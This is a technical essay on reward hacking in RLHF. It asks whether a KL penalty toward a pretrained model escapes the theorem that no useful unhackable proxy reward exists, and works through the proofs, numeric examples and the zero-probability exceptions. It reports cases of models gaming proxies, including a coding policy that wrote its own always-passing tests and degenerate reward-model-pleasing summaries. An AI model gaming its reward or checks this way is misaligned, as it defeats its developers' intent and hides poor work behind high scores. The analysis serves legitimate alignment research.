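# Whether staying close to a pretrained model avoids the impossibility results on unhackable rewards

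## Background: proxy rewards, pretrained models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, and often fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning for qualities that are easier to judge than to demonstrate. The score is nearly always a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can raise its score while getting worse at what they want. A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. A 2022 theorem seems to rule out guarantees against this problem, so whether the penalty can provide one is partly a mathematical question.

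### The training loop

Each round of the loop begins with a prompt, such as a forum post to summarize. The model samples a response, a scoring function gives it a numerical score, and an update algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this loop in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with two million sampled responses per training run.

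In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions in each situation. An action can be a single token or a whole response. The base policy is the pretrained or supervised fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning starts from. The true reward is the objective the designers care about, and the proxy reward is the imperfect score that training optimizes.

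The proxy often comes from human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's output served as the score. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifiable reward instead, which automatically checks, for example, whether the answer matches or the code passes tests.

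Error gets into the proxy at several points. The labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person's edit both improved and shortened a summary, human raters picked the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters picked it only 62.6% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had the more basic problem that labelers favored a quality the researchers didn't have in mind. Their summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers liked this, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

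Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) made this definition formal. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in language models as exploiting shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. Stiennon and colleagues produced an example by optimizing a summarization policy too hard against one of their reward models. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of quite different posts used nearly the same words, and several ended in "pls halp".

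Automatic checks do not remove the problem. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which a policy was trained without any restraint. Under one of the prompts, 49.8% of the policy's answers contained a wrong solution and its own test function, written to always pass.

### The objective and its penalty

The usual restraint changes what training maximizes. Instead of the proxy reward alone, the objective becomes

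E[proxy reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ base policy)

The first term is the average proxy reward over prompts and the responses that the current policy samples. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy, in nats (natural-log units). The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward, and so determines how much reward justifies a departure of a given size (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*).

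Ziegler and colleagues scaled the proxy reward so that its standard deviation was 1 on the base policy's outputs. With β = 0.1, their value for news articles, the penalty for a divergence of 10 nats cancels a gain of one standard deviation in proxy reward. With β = 0.03, their value for Reddit posts, cancelling the same gain takes about 33 nats. Some recent training of reasoning models sets β to zero, which removes the penalty.

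In practice, the training program applies the penalty to each response separately. It subtracts β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the proxy reward, where π(y) is the probability of the response y under the current policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the base policy. This lowers the reward for responses that have become more likely and raises it for those that have become less likely. The average amount subtracted, over responses sampled from the current policy, is exactly β times the KL divergence. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens, so long responses can accumulate more divergence than short ones. A divergence of 10 nats on the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments is about 0.4 nats per token.

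The KL penalty lets the policy move any distance from the base policy if the gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty. But the base policy has zero penalty, so the optimal policy's average proxy reward must exceed the base policy's by at least β times its KL divergence from the base policy. If the proxy reward can rise at most 5 points above the base policy's average and β is 0.1, the optimum lies within 50 nats of the base policy. We can therefore reason about a KL ball, meaning all policies within a given number of nats of the base policy, even when the training objective contains only a penalty. The optimum also has an exact form, the tilted policy, which multiplies the base policy's probabilities by exp(proxy reward / β) and renormalizes.

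Some training runs aim for a specific KL divergence from the pretrained model, or KL budget. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For their style tasks, they raised β when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

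### One divergence by hand

For a single prompt the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

with the sum running over all responses y. Take a prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The base policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and training moves the policy to an even split. Then

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats

The KL divergence comes entirely from B, the response that was rare under the base policy. If the base policy had given B once in a million times, the same even split would have a divergence of 6.21 nats, and this grows without limit as B becomes rarer.

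Now suppose instead that the base policy splits evenly between A and B, and training removes B altogether. B drops out of the sum because the new policy never produces it, which leaves 1 · ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. Removing half of the base policy's behavior therefore produces a KL divergence about a ninth as large as making a one-in-a-million response common.

This asymmetry arises because the formula averages over the new policy's outputs. If the order of the two policies were reversed, it would average over the base policy's outputs. Raising the one-in-a-million response to one half would then give a divergence of only 0.69 nats, however rare the response had been, while removing B would make the divergence infinite. Supervised training minimizes a divergence in that reversed order, from the data to the model, so it pushes a pretrained model to keep some probability on everything in its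 data. The KL penalty does not. If the base policy includes a needed warning in half its answers and the proxy reward favours short answers, a policy that never gives the warning can be within 0.69 nats of the base policy.

How much a rare response adds to the KL divergence depends on how often the policy uses it as well as how rare it is under the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that producing a response a fraction α of the time, when its base probability q is far smaller, adds approximately α · ln(α/q). They searched for token strings that an open reward model scores highly. The best string was so improbable under the base policy, a chat version of Llama 2, that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats and raise the reward by only a few hundredths of a point. A KL penalty would strongly discourage this, but such strings are junk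 that a language model would essentially never write. If a response has a base probability of one in a million, using it 1% of the time adds only about 0.08 nats.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than large language models. In KL-control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL-control to pretrained sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They tuned the models to write melodies and propose drug-like molecules, using a frozen copy of the pretrained network as the prior. They combined a reward with this prior because hand-written rewards are often unreliable and data alone can be insufficient.

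Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) later applied KL-control to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarding chatbots for signs of human enjoyment and for asking questions. Without KL-control, the bot asked a question in every turn and made every utterance the maximum length, in barely coherent English. With KL-control, it produced plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Users rated the bots trained with KL-control well above those trained without it. Compared with the pretrained model, the KL-control bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users but received no better ratings of quality.

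By the time Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to Transformer language models, it served two purposes. The first was to keep the text fluent and varied. A model that Ziegler and colleagues trained for positive sentiment without the penalty wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Korbak and colleagues point out that some collapse would occur even with a flawless reward, because the policy that maximizes expected reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses. The penalty's second purpose was to keep the policy's outputs similar to the reward model's training text, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. Kwa and colleagues regard this purpose, limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, as the main one, and it is the one relevant to the theorem.

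A policy can stay close enough to a pretrained model to write fluently and still produce the text its labelers rate lowest. This happened in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs at OpenAI, when a programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then optimized for the worst-rated text while still keeping the policy near natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The team was asleep during the run, and by the end the model produced only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. A reversed reward is a far cruder fault than an imperfect one, so the episode is little evidence of how often ordinary proxies go wrong.

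The KL penalty remains the standard remedy for reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most earlier work on the problem used it, then proposes a replacement. The penalty's strength is hard to set because, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), too tight a constraint keeps the policy from exploring and too loose a constraint fails to stop the hacking.

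### Three senses of escape

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward and lower the other. They proved that on the set of all stochastic policies, every pair is hackable except in two uninteresting cases, where the rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Taken at face value, this means that no realistic proxy is safe to optimize.

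But training under a KL penalty starts at a pretrained model and stays close to it, rather than searching over all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend on the set of policies, and they conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting that set or limiting the optimization. A KL penalty seems to do both. Whether the theorem is still a problem under the penalty depends on what would count as avoiding it.

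The theorem's proof needs a set of policies in which one can alter a policy slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The simplest way to avoid the theorem would be for the policies near a pretrained model not to form such a set. The theorem would then not apply to them, and a useful unhackable proxy might exist. Whether they form such a set is a question of geometry that can be answered without an experiment.

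Alternatively, the hypothesis could hold but the harm could be small. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if no policy change that raises the proxy lowers the true reward by more than a millionth of a point. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest a looser one that would ignore disagreements between the rewards below some threshold. How small the harm is depends on the size of the KL ball and how much true reward a policy can lose inside it.

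Training might also fail to reach seriously harmful policies even if they are within reach. The theorem makes no assumption about the path that optimization takes, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether training avoids these policies would depend on how particular algorithms, reward models and base policies behave, so the evidence has to come largely from training runs, and a change to any of them could lead training to a harmful policy.

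## The theorem: no useful unhackable proxy on a full set of policies

Training could safely optimize a proxy that ignored some of what the designers care about, as long as the proxy never ranked a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues found that such a proxy exists for some finite sets of policies, but not for a set that contains a policy together with all its slight variations.

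### Hackable, trivial and equivalent rewards

Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under a reward R₁, and J₂(π) the same for R₂. The two rewards are a hackable pair on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable. The definition permits ties, so even with an unhackable proxy, either reward can change while the other stays the same.

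Unhackability is uninteresting in two cases: when one reward is trivial, giving every policy in the set the same value, and when the two rewards are equivalent, ranking the policies in the same order. A useful unhackable proxy would drop some but not all of the true reward's distinctions between policies, without reversing any.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The proxy and the owner's values are then an unhackable pair, because raising the proxy reward means cleaning at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, which makes up for the most the owner can lose, a clean kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair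 is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

Treating rooms as equally valuable when they aren't can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how much their values differ. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. Any two rooms are then worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so the proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

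These verdicts assume that the robot settles on one combination of rooms. If it can randomize, even the proxies that looked safe become hackable. Suppose the proxy ignores only the kitchen, and the robot cleans the attic and kitchen on 80% of days and nothing on the rest. It averages 0.8 on the proxy and 1.6 on the true reward. Cleaning just the attic every day scores 1 on both, so switching to that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The theorem shows that randomization always makes such proxies hackable.

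### Visit counts

The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward received t steps from the start by γ^t. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. The visit count F(s,a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with each occurrence at step t counted as γ^t.

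The total reward of a run is a sum over time steps. Grouping the steps by state and action gives

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

with the sum running over all pairs of a state and an action. The policy affects this formula only through F, so for a given reward the policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts. If we treat a whole response to a single prompt as one action, the visit counts are simply the response probabilities.

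Skalse and colleagues also study an environment with two states, 0 and 1, in which the action chooses the next state. Each run starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. One of their rewards pays 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for going from 0 to 1, 2 for going from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1. The table gives the visit counts of the four policies that always do the same thing in the same state, and each policy's value under this reward.

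| Policy | Stay in 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to state 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Never move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to state 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Unhackable proxies are so scarce because of linearity. Joar Skalse's later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, contrasts rewards with ordinary functions of a number x. The function max(0, x) is zero for all negative numbers, while tanh(x) rises everywhere, but no change in x raises one and lowers the other. This makes max(0, x) a safe simplification of tanh(x). It is possible because max(0, x) is flat in one region and sloped in another, which a linear function cannot be.

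### An easy proof for policies with memory

The result is easiest to prove when a policy can base its actions on the whole history, not just the current state. If two nontrivial rewards are unhackable, they must share a best policy. To see this, take the policies with the highest J₁ and pick one among them with the highest J₂. Any policy with a higher J₂ would have a lower J₁, so the pair would be hackable. By the same reasoning, the two rewards share a worst policy.

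A policy can flip a biased coin at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this policy's values on J₁ and J₂ both rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. So for any other policy π, exactly one λ makes the coin-flipping policy match π on J₁, and exactly one makes it match π on J₂.

If these two numbers differ, the pair is hackable. For example, if π matches the coin-flipping policy at λ = 0.3 on J₁ and at λ = 0.7 on J₂, then the coin-flipping policy with λ = 0.5 is better than π on J₁ and worse on J₂. Since the pair is unhackable, the two numbers must be equal for every policy. Each policy is then at the same point between worst and best under both rewards, so both rank all policies the same way.

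This proof requires a single coin flip to decide which policy the agent follows for the whole run. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go left or right in a hallway. Mixing "always left" with "always right" by a single coin flip gives an agent that picks a direction at random and keeps to it. Mixing the action probabilities in each state gives an agent that wanders back and forth. A policy that sees only its current position can wander like this, but it can't pick a direction at random and keep to it.

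A language model conditions on all the text so far, so sampling token by token can produce any mixture of two distributions over responses. The easy proof therefore covers the set of all language model policies. It does not cover a restricted set, which may not contain the best policy, the worst policy or the mixtures between them. Training that stays near a base policy restricts the set of policies, so the more general theorem is the relevant one.

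### The proof for open sets

A set of policies is open if one can change any policy in it slightly, in every direction, without leaving the set. A direction here is a way of shifting probability between actions in one or more states. Every policy in an open set gives every action some probability, since otherwise there would be no room to lower it. Theorem 1 states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case in which one reward is constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.)

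The proof first moves from policies to visit counts, because a policy's value is linear in them. The visit count F(s,a) is the total discounted number of visits to state s multiplied by the probability of choosing a there. In an open set every policy visits every state, so the policy can be recovered from its visit counts by division, and two different policies never share the same visit counts. Policies and visit counts also have the same number of dimensions. Policies lose one dimension per state because action probabilities must sum to one, and visit counts lose one per state because the visits to a state must equal its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it. By invariance of domain, a standard result in topology, an open set of policies therefore corresponds to an open set of visit counts. This means that the visit counts of any policy in the set are surrounded by a small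 ball of visit counts, each produced by some policy in the set.

Inside this ball, the points with the same R₁ value as the center form a flat sheet, with better points on one side and worse points on the other. R₂ also has a flat sheet through the center. If the two sheets are tilted relative to each other, there is a wedge of points that are better than the center under one reward and worse under the other. The ball extends in every direction from the center, so it contains part of this wedge, and the policies there make the pair hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same sheet and the same better side.

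A proxy can be hackable even if its direction differs only slightly from that of the true reward. Suppose that a unit step in direction x raises both rewards by 1, and a unit step in direction y raises the true reward by 0.1 and leaves the proxy unchanged. Moving 0.01 along x and −0.2 along y raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. If the ball is too small for this step, a shorter step in the same direction still raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, by proportionally smaller amounts.

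The proof must still cover policies in the larger set that lie outside the ball. If two policies in the set have equal value under R₁, we can shrink the differences between their visit counts and those at the center, by the same factor, until both points fit inside the ball. Because values are linear, the shrunken points also have equal value under R₁. The sheets coincide, so these points have equal value under R₂ too, and scaling back up preserves the equality. So any two policies that tie under one reward tie under the other. Since unhackability also rules out reversals, the two rewards must rank the whole set the same way.

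The theorem rules out a common way of thinking about proxies, in which designers specify a narrow task and leave out their broader values because the task doesn't involve them. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the narrow reward is a proxy for the broad one, the two will be hackable, even if the omission looks harmless.

### Restricting to good or nearly deterministic policies

Corollary 2 of the paper extends the theorem to two natural sets that leave out policies no competent training run would produce. One contains the policies whose value is within some ε > 0 of the best possible. The other contains the policies that in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. Both sets contain open sets, so on each of them every unhackable, non-trivial pair of reward functions is equivalent.

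When policies must meet a threshold, some of them can still vary slightly in every direction without failing it. Suppose there are two actions and the policy must give one of them a probability of at least 99%. A policy that gives it 99.5% can move by almost half a percentage point either way and still qualify. Similarly, if a policy's reward must be within ε of the optimum, one can start from an optimal policy, add a little randomness so that every action has some probability, and then vary the result slightly in all directions while staying within ε. Discarding all policies with a low proxy reward therefore does not make an imperfect proxy unhackable. Skalse's summary puts policies sufficiently close to a base policy in the same category, but whether they belong there depends on how one measures closeness.

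### Finite sets and a correction

An open set contains infinitely many policies, so Theorem 1 does not apply to a finite set, such as all the policies that take one fixed action in each state. For finite sets, Theorem 2 shows that any reward R₁ has a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

To find this reward, one gradually turns R₁ into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking of two policies. The policies' values change continuously, so two policies must tie before they swap places. Stopping at the first new tie gives a reward that makes some policies tie that R₁ ranked strictly, without reversing any ranking. The path has to avoid trivial rewards, because otherwise all the policies could become tied at that first tie.

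As Skalse and colleagues published it, the theorem required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that this condition is too weak. With just two policies, a second reward is equivalent to R₁ if it ranks them the same way, hackable if it reverses the ranking, and trivial if it ties them. The same is true of a larger set whose visit counts all lie on one line, because a linear function can only rise, fall or stay constant along the line. In these cases, every path from R₁ to its negative passes through a trivial reward. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line, so that some path avoids the trivial rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the correction minor and the main conclusions unaffected.

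The two-state environment meets the corrected condition. If the proxy is the reward in the table and the true reward differs only in paying 1.2 for staying in state 1, the four policies, in the table's order, have proxy values of 1, 1, 3 and 5 and true values of 1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5. The proxy gives the first two policies the same value, although their true values differ, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. It is therefore a non-trivial unhackable proxy on these four policies.

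The proxy becomes hackable once policies can be even slightly random. For example, one such policy always goes to state 0, except that when it is already there it goes to state 1 one time in a hundred. It never stays in state 1, so its value is about 1.06 under both rewards. Replacing "never move" with this policy raises the proxy from 1 to 1.06 and lowers the true reward from 1.2 to 1.06.

In a summary, Skalse doubts that the finite result has much practical use, because the unhackable proxies it provides can be almost identical to the original reward. Such a proxy may be able to leave out few of the original reward's distinctions between policies. In the two-state environment, for example, any reward that gives three of the four policies the same value also gives that value to the fourth.

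### A more general proof by gradients

Bhamidipaty and colleagues came to the theorem by studying agents that plan with a world model, which is a learned prediction of how the environment responds to actions. If the model is wrong, it can rank two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The proof by visit counts does not work here because the same policy has different visit counts in the model and in the real environment, so there is no single space in which both values are linear. They found a proof that works directly on the policy's action probabilities, and Theorem 1 follows from it as a special case.

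The gradient of J at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises J fastest. It exists for policies that give every action some probability, because J is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities. Wherever the gradients of J₁ and J₂ point in different directions, some direction v raises J₁ and lowers J₂. If the gradients are exactly opposed, v can be the gradient of J₁. Otherwise, solving two linear equations gives a v along which J₁ rises at a rate of 1 and J₂ falls at a rate of 1.

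In the case with unit rates, J₁ is about 2ε higher at the policy a small step ε forward along v than at the policy the same step backward, and J₂ is about 2ε lower. The errors in these estimates are of order ε², so if ε is small enough, they cannot change the signs and both policies remain inside the open set. The reward pair is therefore hackable.

In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set where neither is zero. Because J₁ and J₂ are ratios of polynomials, this alignment extends to all policies that give every action some probability. If two such policies have equal J₁, a path of policies with the same J₁ connects them, and J₂ is also constant along the path because the gradients are aligned. J₂ is therefore an increasing function of J₁, so the two rewards are equivalent.

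### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length meets these assumptions if the state includes the whole text so far. The paper only partly covers infinite sets of policies that contain no open set, giving one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and one that does not.

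Skalse and colleagues see the symmetry of their definition as its main weakness. A proxy and a true reward count as hackable if some obscure policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even though training on the proxy would almost certainly never find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it does little harm that the proxy fails to reward this. Simple policies with low proxy reward and high true reward are more worrying. Training may reach one early, leading developers to trust the proxy, and the true reward then falls as optimization continues. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should weight disagreements between the two rewards by how likely training is to encounter them.

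The gradient proof shows why a hackable pair of rewards need not lead to hacking. Gradient ascent roughly follows the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and a small step in that direction lowers the true reward only if the two rewards' gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. If they are 30 degrees apart, some directions raise the proxy and lower the true reward, as the theorem requires, but a small step along the proxy's gradient raises both.

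Skalse and colleagues did not rely on this because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, and better optimization can suddenly produce a different kind of behavior. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel after researchers tuned its training more carefully, and did so well that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies on imperfect proxies they had built by hand, and found reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

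## Whether a KL ball meets the theorem's hypothesis

A KL ball of any radius above zero contains an open set of policies if the base policy gives every action some probability. Theorem 1 therefore applies, so staying close to a pretrained model does not make any additional proxy unhackable. This deduction confirms, for KL divergence, the claim about policies close to a base policy in Skalse's summary.

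### From a penalty to a ball

Because the base policy pays no penalty, any policy that does at least as well as it on the penalized objective satisfies

KL(policy ‖ base policy) ≤ (gain in average proxy reward) / β

The optimum is one such policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the bound also holds throughout training if it starts at the base policy and follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective, because the objective then never falls. The paper studies rewards of 0 or 1, where the gain cannot exceed the share of responses that the check rejects at the start. If the base policy passes 30% of the time and β is 0.05, training stays within 0.7/0.05 = 14 nats of the base policy. Real training estimates the gradient from samples and takes steps of finite size, so it can exceed the bound.

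At the optimum, we can also work out how loose the bound is. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves that a policy's shortfall from the best penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum. Applying this to the base policy gives

(gain in average proxy reward) / β = KL(optimum ‖ base policy) + KL(base policy ‖ optimum)

The bound is therefore too large by the divergence in the reverse order. For example, if two responses have proxy rewards 0 and 1, the base policy picks each half the time, and β = 1, then the optimum picks the response with reward 1 73.1% of the time, a gain of 0.231 in expected proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.111 nats and the reverse divergence is 0.120, which add up to the bound of 0.231. The two divergences are close whenever the optimum is near the base policy, so the KL divergence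 is then about half the bound.

### Room in every direction

The KL divergence is zero at the base policy and changes continuously as the probabilities change. Small enough changes in any direction therefore keep the policy inside the ball. To see how small, we can use a standard inequality:

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

Suppose the radius r is below 1 nat and every probability changes by less than a fraction √r of its base value. Each term in the sum is then less than r · π₀(y), so the total is less than r. In a ball of 0.01 nats, for example, every probability can rise or fall by up to 10% of its value, in any combination that still adds up to one. These policies give every response a positive probability, and each can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set, so the set is open. Balls of 1 nat or more contain the smaller balls, so they contain an open set too. Only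 a radius of zero fails the hypothesis, because it allows only the base policy. Skalse and colleagues prove their corollary about nearly deterministic policies in the same way.

Making the KL ball smaller does not let more reward pairs qualify for Theorem 1's exemptions, which cover trivial and equivalent rewards. A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, so a reward that gives every policy in a small open set the same value gives all policies the same value, and two rewards that rank the policies in a small open set the same way rank all policies the same way. The unhackable proxies are therefore the same at 0.001 nats, at 10 nats and with no limit.

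In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) read the theorem as allowing an unhackable proxy only if it is a multiple of the true reward, which they consider unlikely in practice. Adding a constant also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If each of a language model's responses is treated as one action, the constant may differ between prompts, but the multiplier must be the same for all of them. Suppose a reward model doubles the true reward on one prompt and matches it on all the others. It is hackable if the true reward varies among responses to the doubled prompt and among responses to at least one other prompt. A policy can then improve slightly on the doubled prompt and lose somewhat more on the other, so that the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

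Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance does not help if the new measure is also continuous and zero at the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence between visit counts (the average squared relative change), which has both properties. Their theory gives a lower bound on how much true reward improves when training optimizes the proxy with this penalty. The bound applies to the policy that optimization produces, so worse policies may still exist nearby.

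### Three responses

A prompt with three possible responses is enough to show the problem.

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The proxy ranks the responses correctly, and its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is 0.98. Its only fault is that it overrates C. The changed policy raises the average proxy reward from 0.90 to 0.91 and lowers the average true reward from 0.70 to 0.69. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

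0.53 · ln(0.53/0.50) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.22 · ln(0.22/0.20) ≈ 0.0063 nats

The change takes probability from B and gives 40% of it to C and 60% to A. Moving probability from B to C gains 2 points per unit on the proxy but only 1 on the true reward, while moving it from B to A loses 1 point per unit on both. The change therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The same happens whenever C gets between a third and a half of the probability taken from B and A gets the rest.

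A smaller ball still allows this kind of trade. With a step one tenth the size, the probabilities are 0.503, 0.295 and 0.202. The proxy rises from 0.900 to 0.901, the true reward falls from 0.700 to 0.699, and the divergence is about 0.00006 nats, a hundredth of what it was. Both rewards change in proportion to the step size, while the divergence is roughly proportional to its square.

For the same reason, maximizing a penalized objective instead of searching the whole ball does not avoid the problem. The larger step gains 0.01 in proxy reward for 0.0063 nats, so it raises the penalized objective for any β below about 1.6. The smaller step does so for any β below about 16. However large β is, some step in this direction raises the penalized objective and lowers the true reward. If the proxy is not trivial, the set of policies that score higher than the base policy on the penalized objective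 also contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too. But training does not have to take such a step, and in this example the exact optimum has a higher true reward than the base policy.

### Distance without direction

Taking the first step in the opposite direction gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. This lowers the proxy to 0.89 and raises the true reward to 0.71, with a KL divergence of 0.0059 nats, nearly the same as before. The divergences are close because, for small changes, KL divergence is approximately half the sum of (change)²/(base probability), which is the same for a step and its reverse. Moya and colleagues describe the penalty as limiting how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

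Moya and colleagues also argue more generally that closeness cannot provide a guarantee. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, and the starting policy produces both kinds. In a second case, the correct and incorrect labels of the accepted responses are swapped. The rewards and the KL penalty are the same in both cases, so training follows the same course. If training makes accepted errors rarer in the first case, it makes correct responses rarer in the second.

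A method that uses only the policy, the base policy and the verifier therefore can't guarantee that it will reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, though it could still do so on a particular task. A guarantee requires more information about which responses are correct, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing some of the accepted responses.

### Actions with zero probability

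Language models normally give every token a positive probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small. This makes the open set very narrow in some directions, but the theorem only requires the probabilities to be positive.

Developers can also set some probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and a mask can forbid tokens that would break a required format. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that if the base policy has such zeros, the KL divergence is finite only for policies that also have zeros wherever the base policy does. No policy in the ball can then be varied in every direction without leaving the ball, so the ball contains no open set and does not meet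 the hypothesis of Theorem 1 as stated.

The theorem applies again once we remove the forbidden actions from the environment. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise counts only feasible actions when it takes the smallest base probability. The base policy gives every remaining action positive probability, so the KL ball extends in every remaining direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that if the base policy gives every action positive probability, the optimal policy under the KL penalty does too, for every positive β.

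Skalse and colleagues assume that every state has the same actions and is reachable. Forbidding some tokens breaks both assumptions, because texts then differ in how many next tokens they allow, and some texts can no longer occur. Dropping the texts that cannot occur from the reduced environment restores reachability. The theorem still holds with unequal numbers of tokens, because a text with k allowed tokens adds k − 1 dimensions to both the policies and the visit counts, so their dimensions still match. At least one text must allow two or more tokens, since otherwise only one policy remains.

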